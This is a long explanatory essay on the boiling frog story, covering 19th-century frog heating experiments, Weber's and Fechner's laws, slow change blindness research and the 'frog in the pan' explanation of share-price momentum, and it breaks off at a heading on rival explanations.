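# Adaptation, thresholds and the perception of slow change

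## The boiling frog story and four ways to miss a decline

In the boiling frog story, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out at once, but a frog that sits in cool water over a low flame stays there as the water warms, and dies. People tell the story to explain why individuals, firms and countries put up with conditions they would have refused if those conditions had arrived overnight. Psychologists have studied parts of this claim for more than a century: how small a difference a person can detect, how standards of comparison move with experience, and how feelings about a lasting change fade. The story combines these separate processes. Physiologists have also experimented on real frogs, and the results were messier than people who repeat or debunk the story usually acknowledge.

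### What the frogs did

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, put frogs in water and heated it quickly. A frog without a brain stayed where it was, but an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C.

Three years later Heinzmann, a medical student at Jena, asked whether a slower rise would give a different result. Physiologists already knew that sufficiently gradual heat, pressure or electric current could destroy a motor nerve without making the muscle twitch. In *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* ("On the effect of very gradual changes of thermal stimuli on the sensory nerves", 1872), he investigated whether sensory nerves behaved the same way, in which case an animal could die of heat without ever making a defensive movement. He began with frogs whose cerebral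 hemispheres he had destroyed. He then hung two intact frogs from a hook through the jaw, but their struggling ended the trials. Next he built a glass basin with moss on the bottom, surrounded by a cardboard wall with viewing holes. The frog could jump away at any time.

Carl Fratscher heated frogs more slowly still in 1875. The table sets these trials beside two modern ones.

| Experimenter | State of the frog | Heating | °C per minute | Outcome |
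|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | Brain removed | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 min | 3.8 | Stayed |
| Goltz, 1869 | Intact | As above | 3.8 | Tried to escape at 25 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | Hemispheres destroyed | From about 20 °C | 0.4 | Tried to escape at 32 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | Intact, free to leave | 23 to 39 °C in 95 min | 0.17 | Sat still until rigid |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | Intact, free to leave | 21 to 37.8 °C in 86 min | 0.20 | Sat still until rigid |
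| Fratscher, 1875 | Intact, two-thirds under water | 20 to 38 °C in 136 min | 0.13 | Stayed, stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, 1875 | Intact, two-thirds under water | 20.3 to 36.5 °C in 139 min | 0.12 | Stayed, stopped breathing |
| Fratscher, 1875 | Frog in a further trial | 21 to 25 °C in 31 min, then 26 to 29 °C in 5 min | 0.13, then 0.6 | Grew agitated and tried to escape in the faster phase |
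| Hutchison, reported 2002 | Many species | Modern tolerance tests | about 1 | Grew active, jumped out if able |
| Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020 | Bullfrogs in a dry container | Several rates | 0.17 to 0.87 | All 15 hydrated frogs left; 8 of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died |

The American biologist William Sedgwick reviewed the early work in 1888 and attributed the disagreement to the rate of heating. Goltz had heated his frogs about twenty times as fast as Heinzmann. Heinzmann's own notes support this explanation, since every trial in which he heated faster than about 0.3 °C a minute failed.

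There are two reasons to be careful with his successes. The first is that he counted a trial as a failure whenever the frog moved, so he would have counted a frog that simply decided to leave as a failed trial. He wrote that a great many trials with intact frogs failed because a slammed door or a falling object startled the animal, and others failed when a frog moved for no reason he could find. The second reason is that he published only a selection of his trials.

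The other difficulty is that heat itself disables frogs. At around 37 °C Heinzmann's animals lost their reflexes and then went into heat rigor, a fatal stiffening. When he plunged a frog straight into water at 37 °C, after five minutes it no longer responded to forceps, a flame, acetic acid or electric current, though it recovered within 25 minutes. He also found that frogs first reacted to sudden immersion when the water was between 36 and 38 °C. So a slowly heated frog loses its ability to respond at about the temperature that ought to hurt, and its stillness there could mean that it felt nothing or that it could not move. The speed of heating did matter at lower temperatures, though. The faster-heated frogs in the table were struggling at 29 or 32 °C, while the slowly heated ones passed those temperatures without moving.

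The experiments behind the boiling frog story never brought the water to a boil. The psychologist Edward Scripture wrote in 1897 that a live frog "can actually be boiled without a movement", and cited a rise of 0.002 °C a second over two and a half hours. That is a total of 18 °C, which would bring water from room temperature to the temperature of a warm bath. At Heinzmann's rate, heating a pot of water from 20 °C to boiling would take more than seven hours.

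Modern biologists reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called it "entirely incorrect". Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, said in 1995 that the first half is wrong as well, because a frog thrown into boiling water dies. *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (Baird, 2012) gives the usual current answer, that a frog will try to leave however slowly the water warms, based on interviews and an experiment by the business magazine *Fast Company*. "However slowly" goes further than Hutchison's evidence, because his tests ran at five or six times Heinzmann's heating rate. The bullfrog experiment is a better test, since its slowest rate matches Heinzmann's. The hydrated frogs left at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate made no difference. The experiment does not repeat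 the 1872 trials, because the frogs were in air and belonged to a different species, but it is good reason to think that a healthy frog usually leaves if it can.

Other animals sometimes match the story. In *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish*, researchers who had the frog legend in mind warmed three lobsters and seven crayfish from 7 to 40 °C at about 1 °C a minute. The animals died without visible stress or movement. But above 32 °C, their nervous systems progressively stopped responding to touch or any other stimulus the researchers applied, which leaves the same doubt as with Heinzmann's frogs.

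### What the story asserts about people

Almost every political camp has used the frog story. In 1960 the *Chicago Tribune* columnist Walter Trohan used it to criticise Americans who wanted a thaw in the Cold War. Survivalists used it in 1980 to predict the collapse of civilisation, and libertarians use it in arguments about civil liberties. The British diplomat Crispin Tickell applied it to climate change in a 1990 lecture, as did Al Gore in a 1989 newspaper article and in the film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), where someone rescues the frog. Patricia Evans used it in 1996 to describe people who stay with verbally abusive partners. Business writers tell it too. The management scholar Manfred Kets de Vries wrote that many organisations begin to resemble the boiled frog as they grow (reprinted in Improbable Research, 2006). Some managers draw the opposite moral, that they should introduce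 changes gradually so that staff will accept them. Finance researchers also have a "frog in the pan" hypothesis, about how investors respond to news that arrives in small pieces.

All of these compare a sudden and a slow route to the same bad end state. The claim is that people object less, or not at all, when the change is slow. This is more specific than saying that people tolerate bad conditions. If they would have tolerated the same conditions overnight, the slowness of the change doesn't explain why they didn't object.

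Experiments on frogs cannot show whether people miss slow changes. A frog regulates its temperature by moving, so its survival depends on leaving places that are too hot. The hydrated bullfrogs behaved as if they had a fixed temperature limit, and left when their bodies reached it, however they had warmed. People have no comparable built-in limit for the state of their courts or the amount of personal data that companies hold about them. They judge such things by learned standards, which can drift. Equally, even if every frog had sat still until it died, voters might still notice every gradual change. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2003 that the story is useful whatever real frogs do, just as people still talk about ostriches with their heads in the sand. That is a fair defence of the story as a figure of speech, but the claim about people needs evidence from people.

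Heinzmann reported a little of that evidence on the last page of his paper. He put two fingers into a glass of mercury while his professor, William Preyer, warmed or cooled it from behind a screen. Over seven minutes the mercury went from 35.8 to 37.1 °C and he felt no change. When it then jumped to 38.3 °C, he felt the warmth immediately. In another trial the temperature fell by 4 °C over a quarter of an hour without his noticing. Some participants reported cooling when the mercury had been getting warmer. These casual trials on a handful of people suggest that a person can miss a slow change of a few degrees. The temperatures were painless, so the trials did not test whether a person would sit still for a slow change that caused pain.

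### Noticing, judging, feeling, acting

A response to decline can fail at four stages: noticing the change, judging the new state to be worse, feeling troubled by it, and acting on it. Versions of the boiling frog story differ in which stage fails. Kets de Vries's frog does not notice that the water is getting hotter. In Daniel Quinn's novel *The Story of B* (1996), the frog sinks into a contented stupor, as a person does in a hot bath, and feels no distress. Tickell warned that people may be ready to react only when it is too late. All four failures look the same from outside because each results in no action.

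If a refrigerator's hum grows louder over two years, its owner may say it sounds the same as ever, while a visitor remarks on it within minutes. This is a failure of noticing. One could confirm this by playing the owner a recording from two years ago and one from today. If she can't tell them apart, the difference is too small for her to hear. If she hears it easily, her hearing is fine, and she missed the change because on any given day she could compare that day's hum only with a memory. The corresponding failure in vision is slow change blindness, in which people miss a large change that happens gradually in plain view.

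A commuter's journey has lengthened from 30 minutes to 50 over six years. He knows exactly how much longer it takes because he has had to set his alarm earlier, yet when asked how the journey is, he says it is normal. He has noticed the change but fails to judge it as a decline. Evidence for this would be that he estimates the change accurately but rates the journey the same as before, while someone who has just moved there from a place with short journeys rates the same 50 minutes lower.

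Distress about a decline can fade even when the person still recognizes the decline and wishes it had not happened. A woman with a bad knee readily says that it is worse than it was three years ago and that she would rather have the old knee back. It upset her badly at first, but now it does not trouble her for weeks at a time. Asking her to rate the knee would not reveal this change in feeling. A researcher would have to ask about her mood at random moments through the day and compare her answers with those from the first months.

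A tenant may see mould spreading on his bedroom wall, think it a disgrace and lose sleep over it, yet stop writing to the landlord because three letters went unanswered. The test for this kind of failure is to make acting easier or more effective. If an inspector with the power to fine landlords opens an office nearby and the tenant is there the next morning, nothing was wrong with his noticing, judging or feeling. One of Heinzmann's frogs is a grim parallel. When he had cooled it to −4 °C, it suddenly tried to flee, but its legs had already frozen.

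People can skip stages or go through them out of order. The tenant might sign a neighbour's petition about mould that had never bothered him, and people often feel uneasy before they can say what has changed. Distinguishing the stages is still useful because a remedy for one failure does little for another. Publishing a chart of journey times would not help the commuter, who already knows what it would show, and the tenant does not need better photographs of his wall.

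### Reference points, criteria and rating scales

A reference point is the level a person compares the present with when judging whether things are better or worse. The commuter's 50-minute journey is 20 minutes too long if his reference point is the 30 minutes it took six years ago, but he may well call it unchanged if his reference point is last month's 49 minutes. Much of the psychology of slow decline concerns what sets the reference point and how quickly it shifts as conditions change.

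A person may say "nothing has changed" because they can't tell the difference or because they are unwilling to report a change on weak evidence. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell two states apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before saying that the states differ.

Suppose three people each hear 200 pairs of refrigerator recordings. In 100 pairs the second recording is louder, and in the other 100 the two are identical. Answering "louder" is a hit when the second recording is louder and a false alarm when the two are identical.

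| Listener | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 40 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Ben | 50 | 14 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 50 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values, so a higher figure means a more cautious listener. Ana hears no better than Ben. She catches far more of the real changes because she says "louder" more readily, which also gives her more false alarms. Ben and Carla miss the same number of changes, Ben because he keeps quiet when unsure and Carla because she can barely hear the difference.

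Hits alone could not have distinguished Ben from Carla, and the same problem arises outside the laboratory. A survey of people living through a decline includes only cases in which something changed. Without a comparison group for whom nothing changed, it can't show whether people who report no change have poor sensitivity or a strict criterion. Incentives also affect the criterion. Someone whose colleagues laugh at false alarms will wait for more evidence before raising another alarm, even though their perception is no worse.

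The last term, scale recalibration, is a change in how someone uses words or rating numbers on a questionnaire, with no change in what the person perceives or feels. A man rates his backache at 6 out of 10. A year later he passes a kidney stone, and now that he knows what a 10 is like, he rates the backache at 3, though it hurts as much as before. In a slow decline, recalibration can keep a rating steady while the experience gets worse. A customer gives a bank's service 7 in 2015 and 7 again ten years later, because by then "7" means "good for a bank nowadays". Her ratings would look the same if she had stopped minding. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look beyond the ratings and ask what she would give up to have the old service back. If she would give up as much as ever, only her use of the scale has changed.

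## The smallest change people notice, and large changes they miss

Whether the owner of a humming refrigerator can tell two recordings of it apart depends partly on how loud the hum was to begin with. An increase that is obvious in a quiet machine disappears in a noisy one. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist at Leipzig, found the same pattern in the 1830s when he asked people to compare weights: the smallest difference they could detect grew in proportion to the weight they started with. As a formula, Weber's law is

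Δ*I* = *k* × *I*

where *I* is the size of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the just-noticeable difference and *k* is the Weber fraction. If *k* is 0.02, a person holding 1 kg notices an extra 20 g, and a person holding 10 kg needs an extra 200 g.

People can sometimes detect differences smaller than the just-noticeable difference. Experimenters set this threshold by convention, often at the difference that people judge correctly on 75% of trials when guessing would give 50%. On the usual statistical model, people still answer correctly about 63% of the time when the difference is half that size.

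In 1860 Gustav Fechner, also at Leipzig, turned Weber's law into a scale of sensation. He assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to what a person feels, so that 20 g on top of 1 kg feels like the same increase as 200 g on top of 10 kg. Sensation *S* then rises with the logarithm of the stimulus:

*S* = *c* × ln(*I* / *I*₀)

where *I*₀ is the faintest stimulus a person can detect and *c* is a constant. The number of just-noticeable steps between two levels is the logarithm of their ratio divided by ln(1 + *k*). Doubling a weight takes ln 2 / ln 1.02, or 35 steps, whether it goes from 1 to 2 kg or from 10 to 20.

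The first six rows of the table come from a list the psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian published in 1971. The last two concern the approximate number sense, the ability to estimate a quantity without counting. Justin Halberda and Lisa Feigenson measured it in 2008 by showing people two sets of items too briefly to count and asking which had more. They estimated the fraction from a model of people's errors, so those rows are only roughly comparable with the others.

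| What people compared | Weber fraction | Just-noticeable steps in a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 0.083 | 9 |
| Brightness | 0.079 | 9 |
| Loudness | 0.048 | 15 |
| Length of a line | 0.029 | 24 |
| Heaviness | 0.020 | 35 |
| Electric shock | 0.013 | 54 |
| Number of items, adults | 0.11 | 7 |
| Number of items, three-year-olds | 0.53 | fewer than 2 |

Weber's law works best in the middle of the range. The Weber fraction climbs steeply for very faint lights and sounds, and with pure tones it slowly shrinks as the tone gets louder. Fechner's law has a separate weakness because it assumes that all just-noticeable steps feel equal, which need not be true. In the 1950s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on how strong a stimulus seemed. Doubling the intensity of a light raised its reported brightness by only about a quarter, while doubling an electric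 current raised the reported strength of the shock roughly elevenfold. The Weber fraction measures how finely people discriminate and is a poor guide to how strongly they feel a change.

### Prices, death tolls and the quality of institutions

The number sense applies to quantities that people see or hear, such as the size of a crowd, but not to printed numbers. Anyone who reads 41,207 and then 41,208 can tell that they differ, so numerals have no just-noticeable difference in Weber's sense.

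Something like Weber's law appears when people decide how much a difference matters. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. 68% said yes when the calculator cost $15, but 29% did when it cost $125. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people similarly judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. But participants in both studies knew exactly how large the difference was, so these results concern how people judge differences, not whether they notice them. A shopper who compares today's price with a vague memory of last year's is closer to the situation Weber studied, because the remembered price is only an estimate.

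It is also doubtful that the mind stores numbers on a logarithmic scale, as Fechner's law would suggest. When people mark quantities of dots on a line, they crowd the large quantities together, which researchers used to take as evidence of such a scale. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2024), in *Serial Dependence in Perception*, attribute the crowding to a drift in people's estimates towards whatever they saw just before. The drift is stronger for large quantities because people estimate those less precisely. A model based on this drift fits the data as well as a logarithmic one and has fewer adjustable parameters. The model is consistent with Weber's law, since errors still grow roughly in proportion to the number, but it does not require Fechner's law.

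When someone writes that rights are eroding "below the threshold of perception", the threshold is a metaphor. A Weber fraction for the quality of a court or a free press would require a magnitude with a true zero, because otherwise the ratio Δ*I*/*I* has no fixed meaning. For example, when the mercury around Heinzmann's fingers warmed from 35.8 to 37.1 °C, its temperature rose by 3.6% in degrees Celsius but by 0.4% in kelvins. The problem is worse for ratings of democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights, long used a scale from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), on which a slip from 1 to 2 is an increase of 100%. If the scale were reversed, the same slip would be a fall of 14%. Some aspects of institutional quality can be counted, such as judges dismissed or weeks taken to answer a request for records. But most citizens see those counts only as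 printed figures, if at all, and their difficulty is judging whether a figure is good or bad, not detecting that it has changed.

### Why small steps are not enough to hide a decline

Even where a threshold exists, it only limits comparisons between neighbouring states, so steps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable difference. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. Nobody could tell any cup from its neighbour, but a drinker who disliked sweet coffee would immediately tell the first cup from the final one.

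Suppose a courier's bag weighs 10 kg and grows heavier by 1% a day, and that her just-noticeable difference is 2%. She can't reliably tell today's bag from yesterday's. After 30 days it weighs 13.5 kg, which is 15 just-noticeable differences above its starting weight. If she could lift the original bag each morning for comparison, she would start to notice the change on the second or third day. With the same comparison, she would notice growth of only 0.1% a day after about three weeks. So a threshold by itself delays detection only until the change reaches one just-noticeable difference.

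For the courier to miss the change for months, something also has to be wrong with her memory of the first bag. One possibility is that the memory is vague. If the errors in what she feels now (*σ*ₙ) and in what she remembers (*σ*ₘ) are independent, the error in comparing them is

*σ* = √(*σ*ₙ² + *σ*ₘ²)

An error of 2% for the present and 15% for the memory gives a total of 15.1%. A more sensitive arm that halved the error in the present would reduce the total only to 15.0%. The error in her memory means she would notice a steady increase after about two weeks instead of two days, but she would still notice it.

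Alternatively, her standard may move. If she compares each day's bag only with the previous day's, the difference is always 1%, and she won't notice however much weight accumulates. Whether people notice a slow change therefore depends largely on how quickly their reference point follows it. But a person who accurately remembers the start will notice a slow change in any quantity she can perceive, however small the steps.

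### Missing a change in plain view

Experiments on vision can separate the effects of memory from those of thresholds, because the total change can be far larger than the smallest change a viewer can see. In *Change Detection*, Rensink (2002) distinguishes change from motion and from difference. A person sees the second hand of a clock move, but knows that the hour hand has moved only because it is no longer where it was. Similarly, nobody sees grass or hair growing, though people often notice afterwards that it has grown.

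Psychologists had known since the 1990s that people overlook large changes that coincide with a blink, a flash or a cut in a film. Some people failed to notice when a stranger they were talking to was replaced. Most researchers assumed that the interruption was essential, because without it the change would attract attention. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested that assumption with photographs in which one thing changed smoothly over 12 seconds, such as the chimney of a house fading away. A comparison group saw the original picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. Everyone knew to look for a change, and afterwards they clicked where they thought it had happened. A separate group, who saw the two pictures swapped instantly with no blank, found more than 90%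 of the changes.

| Change | Gradual, 12 seconds | Across a blank screen | Guessing the place from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object appeared or vanished | 64% | 57% | 16% |
| An object changed colour | 31% | 41% | 20% |

People found 41% of colour changes when a blank screen interrupted their view, but only 31% when they could watch the whole change. If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, people actually saw only about one in seven of the gradual colour changes. The difference between 31% and 41% is weak evidence taken alone, with 12 people in each group and a *p*-value of 0.049. For objects, the difference between gradual and interrupted changes could easily have been chance. The evidence that colours and objects differ in this way is stronger (*p* = 0.009), and the result makes sense because a half-faded chimney is transparent and looks wrong, whereas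 every shade between two colours looks normal.

The changes were visible to anyone attending to the right spot, and within the range tested, larger ones were not reliably easier to find, so a sensory threshold did not cause these failures. Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a continuous picture expect any change to catch their eye, so they don't bother to memorise it. People who know an interruption is coming make more effort to remember. One participant in a pilot study worked out that memorising would help, so she studied the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the film ended, and then looked for what was different.

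Later experiments produced much lower detection rates. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, made cartoon videos in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, changed colour over 16 seconds. A few smaller things changed quickly in the same videos, which gave participants something to report. Of 923 people who each watched one video, 12% mentioned the slow change, while on average they reported 44% of the quick ones. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, and about a quarter noticed blue turning to yellow. The researchers then sped up the colour change in three yellow-to-orange videos where every viewer had missed it, and nearly 80% of a new group noticed it.

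That last comparison is the most relevant to the boiling frog story, because both groups ended up looking at the same orange object and only the speed of the change differed. The quick changes might have distracted people from the slow ones, so the team removed them, and viewers still reported only 4 of 174 slow changes. Selection partly explains the near-total blindness in some of these experiments, though, because for the follow-up with several videos per person, the team picked videos whose changes nobody had noticed before.

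How participants were asked also matters. Simons and colleagues made everyone choose a location, so a participant with a faint suspicion could act on it. In the cartoon experiments, people had to volunteer that they had seen something, and someone who wanted to be sure before speaking up might have kept a suspicion to herself. Some of the difference between 31% and 12% may therefore reflect caution rather than poorer sensitivity.

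### What the viewers remembered

People could miss a slow change because they have forgotten the start, because their memory has changed with the scene, or because they remember both ends but never compare them. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the view of a scene one degree at a time. Many participants missed the rotation and came to treat a considerably different view as the original. When the researchers then returned the scene to its original position in a single step, people who had missed the whole rotation reliably noticed the change.

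The jump back covered the same angle as all the small steps together, so the participants could see a difference of that size. They had missed it when it came in small steps because their memory of the scene had updated without their knowing, like the courier who compares each bag with yesterday's. Oddly, this meant that restoring the original state looked to them like the change.

*Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments that examined that memory more closely. Participants watched a 20-second video in which an area changed colour over 16 seconds. A cover then hid the area for 1.3 seconds. The area returned in its original colour, its final colour or another one, and participants said whether the colour was the same as just before the cover appeared. Some people saw a plain grey cover, which leaves very short-lived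 visual memories intact, while others saw a busy cartoon, which overwrites them.

In the first experiment, with 205 people, those who had seen the grey cover accepted the final colour as "the same" more often than the original one, so they still had a fairly precise memory of the recent past. Those who had seen the cartoon accepted both colours equally often. Another group usually rejected a very different colour, such as purple after a change from yellow to orange, so the cartoon group weren't simply guessing.

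In the second experiment, 96.6% of 417 participants said, when asked directly, that they had not noticed the slow change. The pattern of answers was similar, although the difference between the two kinds of cover was no longer statistically reliable. People also readily accepted a colour from the middle of the change. In the third experiment, with 308 new participants, the colour never changed. Those who saw the cartoon cover accepted the real colour and a neighbouring colour they had never been shown about equally often, while those who saw the grey cover accepted the neighbouring colour less often.

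Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers have a precise but fragile memory and a stable but coarse one. The precise memory is overwritten too quickly to preserve the start of the video. The coarse one lasts, but it holds something like "yellow or orange", which fits the beginning and the end equally well, so comparing the two would not reveal the change.

If this explanation is right, people should notice a change large enough for the coarse memory to register, as the researchers themselves say. Their earlier cartoon videos suggest that this is only partly right. Viewers noticed blue turning to yellow more often than yellow turning to orange, but about three quarters still missed the change from blue to yellow, which even a coarse memory should register. Nobody tested those viewers' memories, so they may have forgotten the starting color altogether. The more natural reading is that many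 remembered enough to tell the two colors apart but never compared them.

### Serial dependence

In the experiments so far, viewers could have seen the present correctly at every moment and still missed the change. Serial dependence is a different kind of error, in which what a person saw recently distorts how the present looks. Manassi and Whitney (2022) showed this with faces in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*. One group looked at a still picture of a face and put its age at 25.5 years on average. Another group first watched a 30-second video of a younger face gradually ageing into the one in the picture, and put the age at 20.2. When the video ran from old to young, people put the final face's age at 18.4, compared with 13 for those who saw only the still picture.

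Each person gave a single rating and did not know until the end that they would be asked about age. The effect was strongest when the researchers laid flickering visual noise over the faces, as they had for the figures above. Without noise, ratings moved 28% of the way back towards the start of the video, compared with about 48% in the noisiest version. The effect persisted when 15 seconds separated the video from the test face, but weakened when the face aged in a few distinct jumps instead of smoothly.

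A tendency to give middling answers would explain some of this, so Manassi and Whitney also tested the face at the middle of the series, aged about 20. People rated it younger after a video that began with the young face and older after one that began with the old face, which middling answers would not produce. The illusion was also one and a half times the just-noticeable difference for the video, so an inability to tell the ages apart does not fully explain it. Researchers still dispute whether the past alters what people see or only what they decide about it. Manassi and Whitney argue that it alters what people see, because their participants had no earlier decision to carry over, but a rating given afterwards cannot settle the question alone.

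Why would the visual system make such an error? Most things stay the same from one second to the next, and each glance is a little unreliable, so averaging over recent glances usually improves accuracy. Cicchini and colleagues write the best estimate of the present, *y*, as

*y* = (1 − *w*) × current + *w* × previous

with the weight on the past given by

*w* = *σ*²(current) / (*σ*²(previous) + *σ*²(current) + *d*²)

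The two *σ*² terms are the variances of the current and previous impressions, and *d* is the difference between the two impressions. The previous impression gets more weight when the current one is less precise. Suppose a person has just seen 40 dots and that each impression has a standard deviation of 5. If the next display has 42 dots, *w* is 0.46, and averaging removes nearly half of the difference. With 50 dots *w* is 0.17, and with 80 it is below 0.02. Averaging therefore reduces a small change by a much larger proportion than a large one, which is a reason to expect the speed of a change to matter even when the end state is the same.

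The same formula shows why serial dependence can't hide a decline indefinitely: the estimate lags behind the present but still follows it. In the ageing video, viewers who would have rated the young face at 13 rated the last one at 20, so they perceived more than half of the ageing. A viewer with a good memory of the first face should still have noticed the change. In *Serial dependence as a mechanism involved in slow change blindness*, Frey and Whitney (2024) report that participants who watched two slowly changing images that were out of step with each other judged them to be more alike than they were at any moment. This result, from a conference abstract, is consistent with serial dependence contributing to slow change blindness, but it doesn't establish how much it contributes.

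### From seconds to years

The laboratory changes lasted between 12 and 30 seconds, and some of the processes involved don't operate over a decade. A visual memory that a cartoon can erase in a second doesn't affect whether someone notices that her street has become noisier since 2015. Coarse memory is more relevant. People who remember only that the street used to be "fairly quiet" may still describe it that way after traffic has increased a good deal.

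It is hard to say whether people miss more or less change over months and years than they do in experiments. Participants were mostly searching for changes, which few people do in ordinary life, so everyday blindness should be worse. But people in ordinary life can also consult photographs and diaries or ask someone else, which participants could not do. Cicchini and colleagues think that laboratory experiments may greatly underestimate serial dependence, because blending could build up over months or years. They suggest that this might help explain why some people with eating disorders, who see themselves in the mirror every day, don't recognise how much weight they have lost. This is a conjecture. The longest gap that Manassi and Whitney tested was 15 seconds, and the effect may not last through a night's sleep. Cicchini and colleagues also give the example of being surprised by an old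 photograph of oneself, which shows that a good record can correct the illusion at once.

People watch a slow decline with many interruptions, because they sleep, travel and think about other things. The colour experiment by Simons and colleagues suggests that interruptions need not make changes harder to notice, and that people may do better if they expect to be tested on what they saw before. However, the interruption in that experiment lasted a quarter of a second. A resident who returns after five years has the advantage that daily exposure hasn't updated her memory of the place, but the memory has also had five years to fade.

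The largest difference is that these experiments used colours, objects and faces in full view, whereas a court's independence can't be seen directly. It usually weakens through separate events, such as a new appointments law or the dismissal of a judge, and a citizen who follows the news can notice each one. If she still believes that little has changed, she has noticed the events but not considered their combined effect.

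## Small steps and large jumps in data and news

People learn about many slow changes from reports, such as a monthly statistic or a share price, and they may not be able to tell whether a small difference between two figures means anything. Suppose the average wait for a hospital appointment is 40 days. It moves up or down randomly by about 4 days from month to month, and it is also lengthening by 0.4 days a month. The real change in any one month is a tenth of the usual fluctuation, so a sensible reader ignores it. After five years the wait has grown by 24 days, six times the usual fluctuation. If it had grown that much in a single month, readers would not have put the increase down to chance.

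The mistake is to dismiss small items one at a time and never add them up. Stock markets are a good place to look for it because researchers can compare companies whose shares rose by the same amount, some in small steps and others in large jumps, and then use later prices to check whether investors had been slow to react.

### Gradual news and share prices

Shares that have done better or worse than others over the past year tend to keep doing so for some months. Economists call this momentum. It is a puzzle because past prices are public, so investors trading on the pattern should have eliminated it.

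Da, Gurun and Warachka (2014), in *Frog in the Pan*, explain momentum by inattention to small pieces of news. Earlier research had assumed an upper limit on attention, so that investors can't keep up when many companies announce earnings on the same day. Da and colleagues also proposed a lower limit, *k*. If *k* is 1% of the share price, an inattentive investor reacts at once to a single item worth 5%, but not to ten items worth 0.5% each. Other investors react to the small items, so the price moves part of the way. It moves the rest of the way when the inattentive investors catch up, and that delayed movement is momentum.

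To test this, they needed to know whether a company's news had come gradually or in jumps. They inferred it from daily price changes over the past year, leaving out the latest month, with a measure called information discreteness:

*ID* = sign of the past return × (share of down days − share of up days)

Two shares can both gain 20% and have different *ID* scores. If the first rose on 60% of days and fell on 40%, its *ID* is +1 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −0.2. If the second rose on 45% of days and fell on 55%, its *ID* is +1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.1. The second share can only have gained 20% if its average rise was larger than its average fall, so a few big days probably account for most of the gain. A low *ID* therefore indicates gradual news, and a high one indicates jumps. The sign term makes the measure work for losses too, so a share that lost 20% with 60% down days scores −0.2. Scores of −0.2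 and +0.1 are both extreme, since the average *ID* was −0.035 with a standard deviation of 0.054.

Each month, Da and colleagues sorted American shares into five groups by past return and then divided each group into five by *ID*. The table gives average returns over the following six months for the most gradual and most sudden fifths of the past winners and losers.

| | Gradual, 1927–2007 | Sudden, 1927–2007 | Gradual, 1980–2007 | Sudden, 1980–2007 |
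|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past winners | 9.56% | 7.53% | 10.54% | 7.60% |
| Past losers | 3.62% | 9.60% | 1.44% | 5.24% |
| Winners minus losers (momentum) | 5.94% | −2.07% | 9.10% | 2.36% |

Momentum was about 8 percentage points stronger after gradual news over the whole period, and nearly 7 points stronger after 1980. Stocks that had performed poorly account for three quarters of the difference over the whole period and a little over half after 1980. Investors therefore seem to have been slow to react to bad news that arrived in small pieces, the case that matters most for the perception of decline.

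The difference was also larger for companies that fewer people watch, such as small ones and those with little analyst or press coverage. It was 6.8 points for shares that few analysts covered and 3.4 points for those with more analyst coverage. The press results are harder to interpret because journalists write more about companies whose shares have just jumped.

Momentum lasted for eight months after gradual news and for two months after sudden news. Prices did not later fall back, as they would have if investors had simply overreacted to a rising share price. So gradual news delayed the reaction but didn't prevent it. Markets have an advantage here because investors can make money by adding up small news items early. People rarely have that incentive to notice other slow changes, such as lengthening hospital waits.

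Some of the difference may come from the sudden group. Over three years, past winners whose gains came in jumps returned 8.5 percentage points less than past losers whose losses came in jumps. That reversal suggests that investors overreact to large news, so comparing the sudden group with the gradual one overstates how much investors underreact to small news.

The measure is crude because it ignores the size of each day's change. Six daily gains of 2% get the same score as five gains of 1% followed by one of 7%. When Da and colleagues gave small daily changes more weight, the difference in momentum rose from 8.0 to 9.6 points, as their hypothesis predicts. A more basic worry is that *ID* describes prices rather than news. A fund that bought shares gradually would push the price up on many days even if there were no news. However, Da and colleagues got similar results when they calculated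 *ID* from changes in analysts' forecasts instead.

News about one company often matters to another, as when a supplier's main customer is in trouble. *A frog in every pan* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that investors underreacted to gradual news from linked companies. When news moved the first company's price by the same total amount in jumps, the linked company's price reflected it quickly. The pattern held for many kinds of link, including coverage by the same analysts.

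### Rival explanations of momentum

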